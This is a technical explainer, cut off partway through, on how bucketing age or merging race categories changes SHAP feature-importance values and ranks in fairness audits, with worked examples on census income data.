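# How Grouping the Values of Age or Race Changes Their SHAP Importance Rank

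## How SHAP ranks features, and how age and race are grouped

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, it gives every *feature*, or model input, a number that represents its contribution. If a model estimates the chance that a bank's loan applicant will repay, for example, the applicant's income might raise the estimate by 0.12, while a short employment history might lower it by 0.05. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, building on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

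Auditors use these numbers partly to see whether a model relies on a *protected attribute*, meaning a personal characteristic, such as age or race, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or policy. They often look at where the attribute ranks among the model's features, which depends in part on how it is recorded. A dataset can record a person's age as 37, "35 to 44" or "under 50", and can sort race into eight categories or two. *Bucketization*, which replaces a feature's values with a smaller number of groups, can move age or race several places down the ranking while nearly every prediction stays the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) presented the first systematic test of this effect in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They regrouped age and race in US census survey data and measured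 how SHAP's results changed, both with newly trained models and with a fixed one.

### Dividing a prediction among features

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain Shapley's formula with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find out what employee $i$ contributes, take some group $S$ of the other employees and note how much the profit grows when $i$ joins them. Do this for every possible group, then take a weighted average:

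$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the whole staff, $|S|$ is the number of people in the group $S$, and $v(S)$ is the profit the group earns on its own. The fraction is the weight. If the staff arrive in random order, it equals the chance that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when $i$ arrives.

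In SHAP, features take the place of employees and the prediction takes the place of profit. The analogy runs into a practical difficulty, because most models cannot run with a feature missing: a model trained on age and education needs a value for both. SHAP gets around this with *background data*, a set of rows from which it fills in a feature's value when it treats that feature as absent. To compute $v(\{\text{age}\})$ for an applicant, SHAP keeps the applicant's own age, copies everything else from a background row, and runs the model on the hybrid. It does the same with every other background row and averages the results. For a model $f$, an applicant $x$ and a background set $B$:

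$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

where $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and $b_{\bar S}$ holds the background row's values for the rest.

A person's SHAP values add up to the model's prediction for that person minus its average prediction over the background data. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Each SHAP value is therefore one feature's share of that difference. *Fidelity*, which is based on the same property, is the share of people whose SHAP values still add up to the decision the model originally made.

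A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000, using only age and whether the person has a degree:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 40 or over | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The background data contain four people, aged 25, 35, 45 and 55. Only the 35- and 55-year-olds have degrees. The model's average prediction for the four is 0.45. It predicts 0.8 for a 50-year-old graduate, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.35 among the features.

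When only age is known, half the background rows supply a degree and half do not, so the average is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. When only the degree is known, half the rows supply an age under 40, so the average is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55. Age adds 0.20 when it comes first (0.65 − 0.45) and 0.25 when it comes after the degree (0.8 − 0.55). Both orders have equal weight, so age gets 0.225. The degree adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes after age, so it gets 0.125. The two values add up to 0.35, as the rule requires.

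Removing the two younger people from the background data raises the average prediction to 0.65 and lowers age's SHAP value to zero, although the model and the graduate haven't changed. Everyone left is over 40, so swapping the graduate's age with one of theirs doesn't change the prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the choice of background data as part of what SHAP measures, rather than as a detail of the calculation. In practice the background set is often small. That paper's experiments use 100 rows, in line with SHAP's tutorials, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses 40.

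Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value in the background data, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. With a weight of 0.01 per year and an average age of 40, a 25-year-old gets a SHAP value of −0.15 for age and a 41-year-old gets 0.01. Ages further from the average get larger SHAP values in magnitude, so moving people's recorded ages closer together or further apart can change the result.

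Calculating SHAP values exactly soon takes a lot of computation, because the formula sums over $2^{d-1}$ groups for each of $d$ features, or 2,048 groups per feature when there are 12. KernelSHAP, a widely used version that works with any model, instead evaluates a sample of the groups and estimates the values by weighted regression. Two runs on the same person can therefore give slightly different values.

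### Marginal and conditional SHAP values

The calculation above filled in the degree from any background row, regardless of the graduate's age. Researchers call this the *marginal* version because it draws the values of absent features from their overall distribution. The *conditional* version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features that SHAP treats as known.

The marginal and conditional versions give the same values when features are independent of each other. In the four-person background, half the people on either side of 40 had a degree, so age carried no information about education. Suppose instead that neither of the two younger people has a degree and both older people do. The average prediction is now 0.5, which leaves 0.3 to divide between the features. The marginal version ranks age first, giving it 0.20 and the degree 0.10. Under the conditional version,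 knowing that someone is over 40 means knowing that they have a degree, and vice versa. Either feature alone raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, so the two tie at 0.15 each.

Conditional values can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not include body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This is a nuisance for someone debugging the model, but it may be useful to someone who suspects that a model indirectly uses a protected characteristic through correlated features.

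Marginal values avoid this, but calculating them means running the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such combinations may make the values misleading when features correlate strongly. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, nonetheless defends the marginal version, arguing that the conditional one is unsound as a causal account. Chen and colleagues keep both, using marginal values to describe the function the model computes and conditional values to describe the information it draws on. Their position is more useful for an audit, where either description may matter, provided the auditor knows which version the software has calculated.

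It is not always obvious whether a SHAP value is conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which produces the marginal version. According to lecture slides from LMU, a university in Munich, practical tools such as KernelSHAP use the marginal version with background data. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, has two variants, which Chen and colleagues class as marginal and conditional.

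### From SHAP values to a SHAP rank

The sign of a SHAP value shows whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down. A feature's *SHAP rank* is its place when one sorts the features from largest to smallest absolute value, so −0.30 comes ahead of 0.20. Rank 1 is the most important, so a larger average rank for age in Hwang and colleagues' charts means that age matters less.

Ranking features by SHAP importance discards the size of the gaps between them. If age has an importance of 0.30 and the next feature has 0.05, age can lose four-fifths of its importance and still rank first. But if age has 0.051 and five other features lie between 0.042 and 0.050, a loss of 0.01 drops age five places.

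Strictly, a SHAP rank belongs to one prediction about one person. Statements about a whole model need some form of averaging, and there are several. In SHAP's *bar plot*, a page of the software's documentation, a single person's values produce a local chart, while the values of many people produce a global chart of each feature's mean absolute value. Hwang and colleagues also average the ranks themselves: they find age's rank for each person, then take the mean. The two summaries can disagree, as three invented people show:

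| | Age (absolute SHAP value) | Education (absolute SHAP value) | Rank of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Person B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Person C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.113 | 0.10 | 1.67 |

Age ranks first in the global chart because person A's large SHAP value for age dominates the mean. Education has the best average rank, 1.33, because it ranks first for two of the three people. Person A could not learn from either ranking that age decided most of their case.

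### Putting ages into buckets

There are two standard ways to cut a range of ages. *Equi-width buckets* span equal ranges of values, and *equi-depth buckets* hold roughly equal numbers of people. Take nine people aged 19, 22, 24, 27, 31, 36, 44, 58 and 79, and make three buckets each way:

| Type | Range | People | Midpoint | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equi-width | 19 to under 39 | 19, 22, 24, 27, 31, 36 | 29 | 25.5 |
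| Equi-width | 39 to under 59 | 44, 58 | 49 | 51 |
| Equi-width | 59 to 79 | 79 | 69 | 79 |
| Equi-depth | 19 to 24 | 19, 22, 24 | 21.5 | 22 |
| Equi-depth | 27 to 36 | 27, 31, 36 | 31.5 | 31 |
| Equi-depth | 44 to 79 | 44, 58, 79 | 61.5 | 58 |

Equi-width buckets hold uneven numbers of people when most people are young, and here one bucket holds only one person. Equi-depth buckets are narrow at ages with many people and very wide at ages with few, so the last one groups a 44-year-old with a 79-year-old.

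A model trained on ages in years cannot take "44 to 79" as an input. It needs a *representative value*, a single number that stands for everyone in the bucket, usually the midpoint or the median. The choice matters because the 44-year-old in the table can enter the model as 49, 51, 58 or 61.5. Patel uses midpoints with a US census dataset from 1994. With three equi-width buckets, everyone younger than 41.3 becomes 29.2. With three equi-depth buckets, everyone from 44 to 90 becomes 67. Both schemes change a person's age by 6.4 years on average. Hwang and colleagues use the median age in an example with 12 equi-width buckets. Someone who trains a new model on the grouped data can instead number the buckets or give each one its own column.

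### Merging race categories

Race categories have no order, so groups of them have no width or midpoint, and any category can be grouped with any other. There are 15 ways to group four categories, including keeping them all separate and merging them all, and 4,140 ways to group eight.

The census survey files that Hwang and colleagues use have eight race categories, including one for people of mixed race that does not record which races they identify with. The researchers use four categories as their baseline: White, Black, Asian and Other. They then combine these into coarser versions, some of which separate a single category, such as Asian, from the rest. Others pair the categories, such as White with Black and Asian with Other, or White with Asian and Black with Other. Two versions have three groups, merging Other with either Asian or Black.

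Most models also need categories in numerical form. *One-hot encoding* turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value, so that a Black applicant has a 1 under "Black" and a 0 under "White", "Asian" and "Other". If SHAP treats each column as a separate feature, race has four SHAP values instead of one. These values can overlap. For example, a biased lending model may raise a White applicant's score both for being White and for not being Black. Hwang and colleagues add the columns' SHAP values to get a total for race.

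Patel avoids the split by keeping the encoding inside the model. The explainer handles 12 features, which the model then expands into 106 columns. If the explainer had worked on the columns, occupation alone would have received 15 separate SHAP values. A rank among 106 columns is also hard to compare with a rank among 12 features.

### Why people group values, and why auditors look at ranks

Analysts usually group the values of age or race for reasons unrelated to explaining a model, and small samples are a common one. When a dataset has only a few people of some race, analysts often put them in an "other" category. Hwang and colleagues point out that the resulting groups can be arbitrary.

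Privacy is another reason to group ages. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* sets out how hospitals and insurers can strip records of identifying details before sharing them. Those that follow its fixed list of removals must delete ages over 89 or merge them into a single category of "90 or older". Alternatively, an expert can judge the risk and decide how coarsely to group the data. In the guidance's example, patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91 become "under 21", "21 to 34", "35 to 44" and "45 and over". A stricter variant groups people until every record matches at least one other on age, sex and postal code. For the same four patients, that means splitting age into two groups at 30 and deleting sex.

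Age bands are also easier to read than single years, and they suit scorecards, the tables lenders use to assign a fixed number of points to each band. A linear model's prediction can only rise or fall steadily with raw age, but if each band has its own column, the prediction can rise through middle age and fall again later. *Using KBinsDiscretizer to discretize continuous features*, from the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates this. It adds that grouping generally brings no benefit to models built from decision trees, which can already split the data anywhere. Patel uses tree-based models, as do Hwang and colleagues, so better accuracy would be a weak reason for grouping age in either case.

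The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority received answers from 118 firms for their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP. Hwang and colleagues (2026) observe that people typically read such explanations as ranked lists of the most important features.

A high SHAP rank for a protected attribute suggests that the attribute strongly influenced the decision, which US law on disparate treatment may forbid. Auditors apply the same reasoning to features that can stand in for a protected attribute. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an audit in which zip code ranks third in importance and the auditor may conclude that the model discriminates by proxy. Other reviews report the size of the SHAP value alongside a direct comparison of groups. *FairLint-DL* (2026),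 which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports an importance of only 0.010 for race in a model of income. It also reports a ratio of 0.564 between racial groups' rates of favorable predictions, where 1 would mean equal rates.

An auditor may never see the original values. In the audit that Hwang and colleagues imagine, the company hands over the model and data it has already processed, so the auditor can calculate a SHAP rank for age only from the buckets the company chose.

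## Why merging values changes a SHAP value when relabelling them does not

An analyst can record ages in months instead of years without changing any SHAP values, as long as they also adjust the model to read months. Recording the same ages as "under 50" and "50 and over" usually does change the values, because the analyst can convert months back into years but can't recover an age of 25 from "under 50".

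### Relabelling

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, proved that relabelling is harmless for a global measure of importance. They score a group of features $S$ by how much of the variance in the model's output those features explain:

$$v(S) = \operatorname{var}\bigl(E[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

Shapley's formula then divides the total variance among the features. If every age gets its own code, and the model decodes it before making a prediction, each group of features explains exactly as much variance as before, because each code stands for only one age. The formula therefore gives each feature the same share. The codes don't have to keep the ages in order, so 25 could become 7 and 26 could become 3.

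In a linear model with independent features, a feature's importance on this measure is its squared weight times its variance. Switching age from years to months multiplies its variance by 144 and divides its squared weight by 144, so its importance stays the same.

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) proves the corresponding result for individual predictions. Its Proposition 2.1 applies to conditional SHAP values and to smooth transformations with a smooth inverse, such as replacing income with its logarithm. For marginal values, a short argument is enough. SHAP runs the model on hybrids of the applicant and a background row. Converting a hybrid's age to months gives the same row as converting the data first and then building the hybrid, so the adjusted model returns the same prediction for every hybrid.

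Proposition 2.2 extends the result to categories. Race gets the same conditional SHAP value whether the model takes it as one feature or as several yes-or-no columns, provided that SHAP adds and removes all the columns together.

All these results compare two ways of writing the same model. But training a new model on the transformed data generally produces different predictions, as Amoukou and colleagues point out. For example, a linear regression on income fits a straight line, while a regression on the logarithm of income fits a curve.

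Merging falls outside the theorems because it has no inverse. If a model predicts different outcomes for people aged 25 and 45, no rewritten version of it can reproduce both predictions from "under 50" alone. When Amoukou and colleagues introduce Proposition 2.2, they give discretizing a feature as an example of splitting it into columns that carry the same information, but this is true only if each bin contains a single value.

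### What merging does to age's SHAP value

The effect is easiest to derive for an *additive* model, whose score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. Write $g(a)$ for the contribution of age $a$ and $\bar g$ for its average over the background data. Age's SHAP value is then

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = g(a) - \bar g$$

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) gives this formula for a feature that is independent of the others and enters the model additively. For marginal SHAP values, the formula holds even without independence, because swapping the applicant's age into a background row changes an additive score by the difference in $g$ between the two ages, whatever the other features are. Averaging this difference over the rows gives the formula.

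Suppose that after grouping, everyone in a bucket receives the average $g$ of its members. Each member's SHAP value for age is then the average of the members' SHAP values for age before grouping. This has two consequences for age's importance across the whole population.

The first concerns the variance of age's SHAP values. The variance before grouping splits into a part between buckets and a part within them:

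$$\operatorname{var}(\phi_{\text{age}}) = \operatorname{var}\bigl(E[\phi_{\text{age}} \mid \text{bucket}]\bigr) + E\bigl[\operatorname{var}(\phi_{\text{age}} \mid \text{bucket})\bigr]$$

Grouping removes the second term and leaves the first, so the variance falls by exactly the within-bucket variance. Owen and Prieur show that, for additive models with independent features, their measure of a feature's global importance equals the variance of its contribution, so it falls by the same amount.

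The second concerns the mean absolute SHAP value, which SHAP's global bar chart shows. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values:

$$\bigl|E[\phi_{\text{age}} \mid \text{bucket}]\bigr| \le E\bigl[\,|\phi_{\text{age}}| \mid \text{bucket}\,\bigr]$$

The two sides are equal unless the bucket contains both positive and negative values, which partly cancel when averaged. Mean absolute importance therefore cannot rise, and it falls only if some bucket mixes people whose age contributes more than average with people whose age contributes less.

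The averaging that this derivation assumes occurs in two situations. If $g$ is a straight line, a fixed model gives the bucket's average contribution when everyone in the bucket is assigned its mean age. A new additive model trained on the buckets to minimize squared error also learns the average, provided the features are independent and there is plenty of data.

### Ann, who is 25

Hwang and colleagues introduce the effect with an invented loan applicant called Ann. Her age is unusually low in the lender's data, but once the lender groups ages at 50, being "under 50" looks typical. They give no SHAP values for this example, so the figures below are invented. Ages 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 are equally common and have SHAP values of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The average score is zero, and the lender rejects anyone who scores below zero. Ann is 25, and her other SHAP values are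 −0.6 for education, −0.5 for hours worked and +0.3 for occupation.

Before grouping, Ann's age has a SHAP value of −0.8 and ranks first. The "under 50" bucket contains the ages 25, 35 and 45, whose contributions average −0.4. Grouping therefore halves the SHAP value of Ann's age, which drops to third place behind education and hours. Her score rises from −1.6 to −1.2, so the model still rejects her.

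If the lender kept its original model, the model now receives Ann's age as 35. Her SHAP values then describe the rejection of someone ten years older than her with the same education, hours and occupation. Patel proves more generally, for KernelSHAP, that placing a grouping step in front of a fixed model is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model on grouped data.

For a 45-year-old with the same other values, grouping makes age look more important. Before grouping, age has a SHAP value of 0 and ranks fourth. Afterwards it has a SHAP value of −0.4 and ranks third, ahead of occupation. The applicant's score falls from −0.8 to −1.2, as it would if they were ten years younger. In general, averaging increases age's importance for people whose SHAP value for age was closer to zero than their bucket's average, and reduces it for those whose value was further from zero with the same sign.

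The table shows age's SHAP value at each age under four treatments. The last treatment keeps the split at 50 but sets the age of everyone in the older bucket to 75.

| Age | Ungrouped | Split at 50 | 35 to 55 merged | Split at 50, older people entered as 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| 35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.96 |
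| 65 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Splitting at 50 halves the importance of Ann's age without changing the mean absolute value. The younger bucket contains nobody with a positive value and the older one contains nobody with a negative value, so positive and negative values don't cancel within either bucket. The variance falls from 0.32 to 0.24, with 0.064 of the drop coming from the younger bucket and 0.016 from the older one.

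Merging the ages from 35 to 55, by contrast, lowers the mean absolute SHAP value of age by a third, because the −0.4 of the 35-year-olds cancels the 0.4 of the 55-year-olds. Ann is outside the merged bucket, so her age keeps its SHAP value of −0.8 and still ranks first. An auditor who saw only the global chart would notice this grouping and miss the one that affected Ann.

The same split can lower the mean absolute value much more if the score rises and then falls with age. Suppose the five contributions were −0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6. The mean absolute value is again 0.48. Splitting at 50 puts low and high contributions together in both buckets, which average 0.13 and −0.20, and the mean absolute value drops to 0.16. Age still affects every score in the original model, but the buckets separate young from old, while the model mainly separates the middle-aged from everyone else.

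### When the representative age is not the average

The rule that mean absolute importance can't rise depends on each bucket taking its members' average contribution. The contribution at a representative age can easily differ from that average. In the example, people in the "50 and over" bucket have a mean age of 60, but an analyst who treats the bucket as running from 50 to 100 would use its midpoint, 75. The contribution rises by 0.04 per year of age, so it is 1.2 at age 75, twice the bucket's true average.

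This also affects people in the other bucket. The average contribution of age across the population rises from 0 to 0.24, and everyone's SHAP value for age is calculated relative to that average. Ann's age is still entered into the model as 35, and her score is still −1.2, but the SHAP value of her age goes from −0.40 to −0.64. This moves age back above education into first place. Mean absolute importance rises to 0.77, well above its level before grouping.

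Wide buckets at the top of the age range are especially likely to overstate ages, because most of their members tend to be near the lower end. With three equi-depth groups, Patel's top bucket replaces every age from 44 to 90 with the midpoint, 67, which is probably well above the group's average age. Whether that exaggerates age's importance depends on how the model's predictions change with age. A random forest may predict much the same for people aged 55 and 67, and the overstatement would then matter little.

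### Merging race categories

The same arithmetic works for race, although the categories have no order. Suppose that 65% of applicants are White, 20% Black, 7% Asian and 8% Other, and that race contributes 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 to their scores, in that order. The average contribution is 0.078. Subtracting it gives the SHAP values in the first row below. The other rows show the values when each merged group takes its members' average.

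| Grouping | White | Black | Asian | Other | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 0.22 | −0.58 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| White with Black, Asian with Other | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| White, everyone else | 0.22 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.29 |
| White with Asian, Black with Other | 0.20 | −0.52 | 0.20 | −0.52 | 0.29 |

Merging White with Black applicants, and Asian with Other, removes about four-fifths of race's mean absolute importance. The largest positive and negative contributions are now in the same group, which contains 85% of the applicants. A group that large mostly determines the overall average, so the two averages must be close.

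The consequences are worst for Black applicants. Race lowers their scores more than anyone else's under the four-category model, but after this merger it has a small positive SHAP value in their explanations, so they would see race listed as a slight advantage.

Merging all the non-White values of race into one hardly changes the mean absolute SHAP value, because White applicants are above the average and nearly everyone else is below it. Only Asian applicants, whose SHAP value was 0.02, partly cancel the negative values in the merged group, and this lowers the mean absolute value by just 0.003. Individual explanations can still change a lot, as when an Asian applicant's SHAP value for race goes from 0.02 to −0.41.

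Of the 15 ways to group the four categories, only four leave the mean absolute value exactly unchanged. These are the ones that never put a White or Asian applicant in a group with a Black or Other applicant. For a different model, different groupings would leave the value unchanged. On census data, for instance, Hwang and colleagues found that merging White people with either Asian or Black people could reduce race's importance to almost zero, whereas here only merging White with Black applicants does so.

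Averaging is a more natural assumption for a retrained model than for a fixed one, because a fixed model has no category halfway between White and Black. Someone who keeps the original model has to enter a merged group as one of its members. If they enter White and Black applicants as "White", and Asian and Other applicants as "Other", the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.15 instead of 0.06. A Black applicant's score also rises by 0.8, so this method is more likely to change the decision.

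### Adding up one-hot columns

Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP values of race's one-hot columns. This practice is common enough that an R function, *collapse_shap*, does it. The question is whether the total matches race's *true* SHAP value, the value it would have if the model took race as a single feature.

For marginal SHAP values in an additive model, it does. Suppose column $k$ has weight $w_k$ and contains a 1 for a share $p_k$ of the background data. Its SHAP value is $w_k(z_k - p_k)$, where $z_k$ is 1 if the applicant belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. Adding these up leaves the weight of the applicant's own category minus the average weight, which is exactly $g(\text{race}) - \bar g$. For a Black applicant in the example above, the four columns come to

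$$-0.195 - 0.400 - 0.007 + 0.024 = -0.578$$

The SHAP values of the individual columns are less reliable than their sum. A modeller could subtract 0.3 from all four weights and add 0.3 to every applicant's score without changing any prediction. The column for "White" would then have a SHAP value of zero for everyone, and the Black applicant's value for the "Black" column would change from −0.400 to −0.640, but the total would still be −0.578. If an auditor ranks the columns separately, race's place in the ranking depends partly on this arbitrary choice of weights.

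The sum can be wrong when features *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a model gives one point to White graduates and another 0.1 to every graduate. Half the people in the background data are White and half are Black, and half of each group have degrees. The model is a decision tree that awards the point if the "White" column contains 1, the "Black" column contains 0 and the applicant has a degree. Every real person in this example passes both race checks or fails both. But SHAP can take one column from the applicant and the other from a background row, creating an artificial row marked as both White and Black.

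For a White graduate, the two methods disagree about which feature matters more:

| Treatment of race | Race | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Two columns, added up | 0.417 | 0.383 |

The disagreement comes from the orders in which features can be added. The degree contributes 0.55 if both race columns are already present and 0.30 otherwise. It comes last in half the orders when race is one feature, but in only two of the six orders when race is two columns. In another two of those six, it comes between the race columns, which can't happen when race is a single feature.

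The *Owen value*, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to teams, leaves out those in-between orders. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give a formula for it, which for column $i$ amounts to

$$Ow_i = \sum_{A}\sum_{B} \alpha_A\,\beta_B\,\bigl[v(A \cup B \cup \{i\}) - v(A \cup B)\bigr]$$

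with the weights

$$\alpha_A = \frac{a!\,(m-a-1)!}{m!}, \qquad \beta_B = \frac{b!\,(c-b-1)!}{c!}$$

Here $m$ is the total number of original features. $A$ runs over every selection of the other original features, including none, and contains all the columns of the $a$ features selected. Another feature's columns are therefore either all present or all absent when column $i$ is added. $B$ runs over every selection of the other columns that represent the same feature as $i$, and contains $b$ of that feature's $c$ columns. The weight $\alpha_A$ is the usual Shapley weight applied to whole features, and $\beta_B$ is the same weight applied to columns within one feature. In the example, each race column gets 0.1875, and the two add up to the correct 0.375.

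Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that, for marginal values, the Owen values of a feature's columns always add up to the SHAP value of the original feature. They call adding up the columns' ordinary SHAP values instead "a common misconception".

Someone who needs only the total can treat the columns as one player from the start. Jullum and colleagues call this groupShapley and suggest it for one-hot columns. It also reduces the computation. Eight race columns and seven other features make 15 players, so Shapley's formula has 16,384 terms for each player. With race as one player, there are eight players and 128 terms for each. Seldon's `alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers` module lets users group the columns before the calculation or add up their SHAP values afterwards. Encoding the categories inside the model, as Patel does,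 gives the same result as grouping.

Every categorical feature needs this treatment, including those the auditor isn't interested in. If race is one player but occupation's 15 columns are still separate players, the extra players can change race's share of any interaction between the two features.

### How much adding up the columns matters

The size of the error depends on the model and the data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, tested it on the 1994 census dataset that Patel also uses. They trained a random forest on marital status, type of employer, race and education, then explained 5,000 predictions in two ways, first by adding up the columns' SHAP values and then by treating the columns as one player. The order of the four features differed in 10% of cases. In one case, education was important under the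 first method and unimportant under the second. They caution that the proportion could be higher or lower on other data.

In their 2022 paper, Amoukou and colleagues used a simulated model in which each category had its own weights for three numerical features. This was a severe test because the category determined the effect of every other feature. The differences were much larger in this model, and adding up the columns often gave the categorical feature the wrong sign.

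Jullum and colleagues used simulations to find out why the two methods disagree. They divided ten normally distributed features into three or five groups and calculated conditional SHAP values for 100 observations. In a linear model, the methods agreed as long as the features were independent, even after the researchers added products of features from different groups. The disagreement grew as the features became more correlated.

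Those results fit the arithmetic, because SHAP divides a product of two independent features equally between them, so each group gets half under either method. When features are independent, the two methods can differ only if an interaction involves at least two members of one group and a feature outside it, like the two race columns and the degree in the decision tree.

The researchers also found a large discrepancy for a model with nonlinear interactions, even though the features were independent and each interaction involved only two of them. Exact SHAP values would agree under those conditions. The researchers estimated theirs from 1,000 random draws, so the discrepancy is more likely to come from sampling error than from a real difference between the methods.

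Different race groupings are harder to compare because merging four categories into two removes information about race and also halves the number of columns. In a model with interactions, halving the columns can change the summed total by itself. Hwang and colleagues use tree-based models that can contain such interactions, so some of the change they measure for race may come from the number of columns. Their results for age avoid this problem when age remains a single number.

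### Interactions, dependent features and retrained models

The derivation for age assumed that each feature contributes separately to the score. With interactions, no single function $g(a)$ describes the effect of age, and grouping ages can change the SHAP values of other features too. Suppose Ann's score includes the product of an age term of −0.8 and an hours term of 0.5, where the two terms are independent and each averages zero. SHAP divides the product of −0.4 equally, giving −0.2 to each feature. If grouping ages halves the age term, each share shrinks to −0.1, so hours loses importance even though only age was grouped.

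Interactions also make it harder to choose a representative age. If scores rise steadily with age for graduates but jump at 60 for everyone else, the age that gives graduates their average score for the bucket may not do the same for the others. The limit on mean absolute importance still holds if the features are independent and the model gives each bucket its members' average prediction for every combination of the other features. Few fixed models will do this with one representative age per bucket.

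The variance of a feature's SHAP values also becomes harder to interpret when features interact. In an additive model with independent features, it equals the feature's importance on Owen and Prieur's measure. If the model is just the product of two independent features that average zero, that measure gives each feature half the output's variance. But each feature's SHAP values are half the product, so their variance is only a quarter of the output's.

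Dependence between features matters mainly for conditional SHAP values, which can give age part of the credit for features that correlate with it. Owen and Prieur calculate the size of this effect for a model that uses only one of two normally distributed features with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. The unused feature still receives a share of $\rho^2/2$ of the total importance, or 32% when the correlation is 0.8. Grouping ages weakens the link between age and the other features, so it can reduce the credit age receives for those features as well as the credit for its own effect.

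It also affects the columns that represent race. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with three features, in which the model multiplies the second by the third and ignores the first. The first two are correlated with each other but independent of the third. Adding up the conditional values of the first two gives the wrong total for the pair, because the unused feature changes how SHAP divides the credit. Treating the pair as one player fixes this. They also prove that marginal and conditional values agree when the players are groups of features that are independent of each other, even if the model contains interactions between groups.

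Retraining causes a different problem, because the new model can recover the lost information from other features. Suppose everyone in the example started work at 20, so years of experience always equals age minus 20, and the original model uses only age. After the lender groups ages at 50, a retrained model can recover everyone's exact age from their experience and reproduce all the original predictions without using the age column. Under marginal SHAP, Ann's value for age then goes from −0.8 to zero, and her value for experience goes from zero to −0.8. Under conditional SHAP, both features start at −0.4, because either one reveals the other. After grouping, age has −0.2 and experience has −0.6. Age becomes less important under both versions of SHAP, even though the lender treats applicants of every age exactly as it did before.

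## Retraining the model on grouped ages and races

Hwang and colleagues first ran a *retraining test*, in which they grouped the ages or races in a dataset, trained a new model on the result, and compared its SHAP values with those of a model trained on the ungrouped data. Coarser groups made age and race less important on average, and moved age many places down the ranking for some people. But each grouping had its own model, so a lower rank could mean the new model relied less on age.

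### The census data and the design

The data come from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turns the survey's public records into several prediction tasks. One of them, ACS Income, is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It covers people over 16 who usually worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100. The paper uses the $50,000 threshold so that the task can replace the 1994 census dataset that Patel uses.

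The standard version has ten features: age, sex, race, education, occupation, type of employer, hours worked, marital status, place of birth and relationship to the household's reference person. Hwang and colleagues use eight features, five of them categorical, for 46,144 people in Virginia in 2018.

Their model is XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They tune its settings for accuracy and one-hot encode every categorical feature. For each grouping, they group the values in both the training data and the data they explain, so the SHAP values describe a model trained without the original values.

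The baseline model for age is trained on ages in years, and the one for race is trained on the four broad categories. Those categories already merge smaller ones, such as the three codes that Ding and colleagues list for American Indian and Alaska Native people, so the race results show the effect of merging categories a second time.

### Age

As the number of buckets increased, the average SHAP value of age rose, its average rank moved closer to 1, and it ranked first for a substantially larger share of people. The SHAP averages presumably use absolute values, since positive and negative values would otherwise largely cancel.

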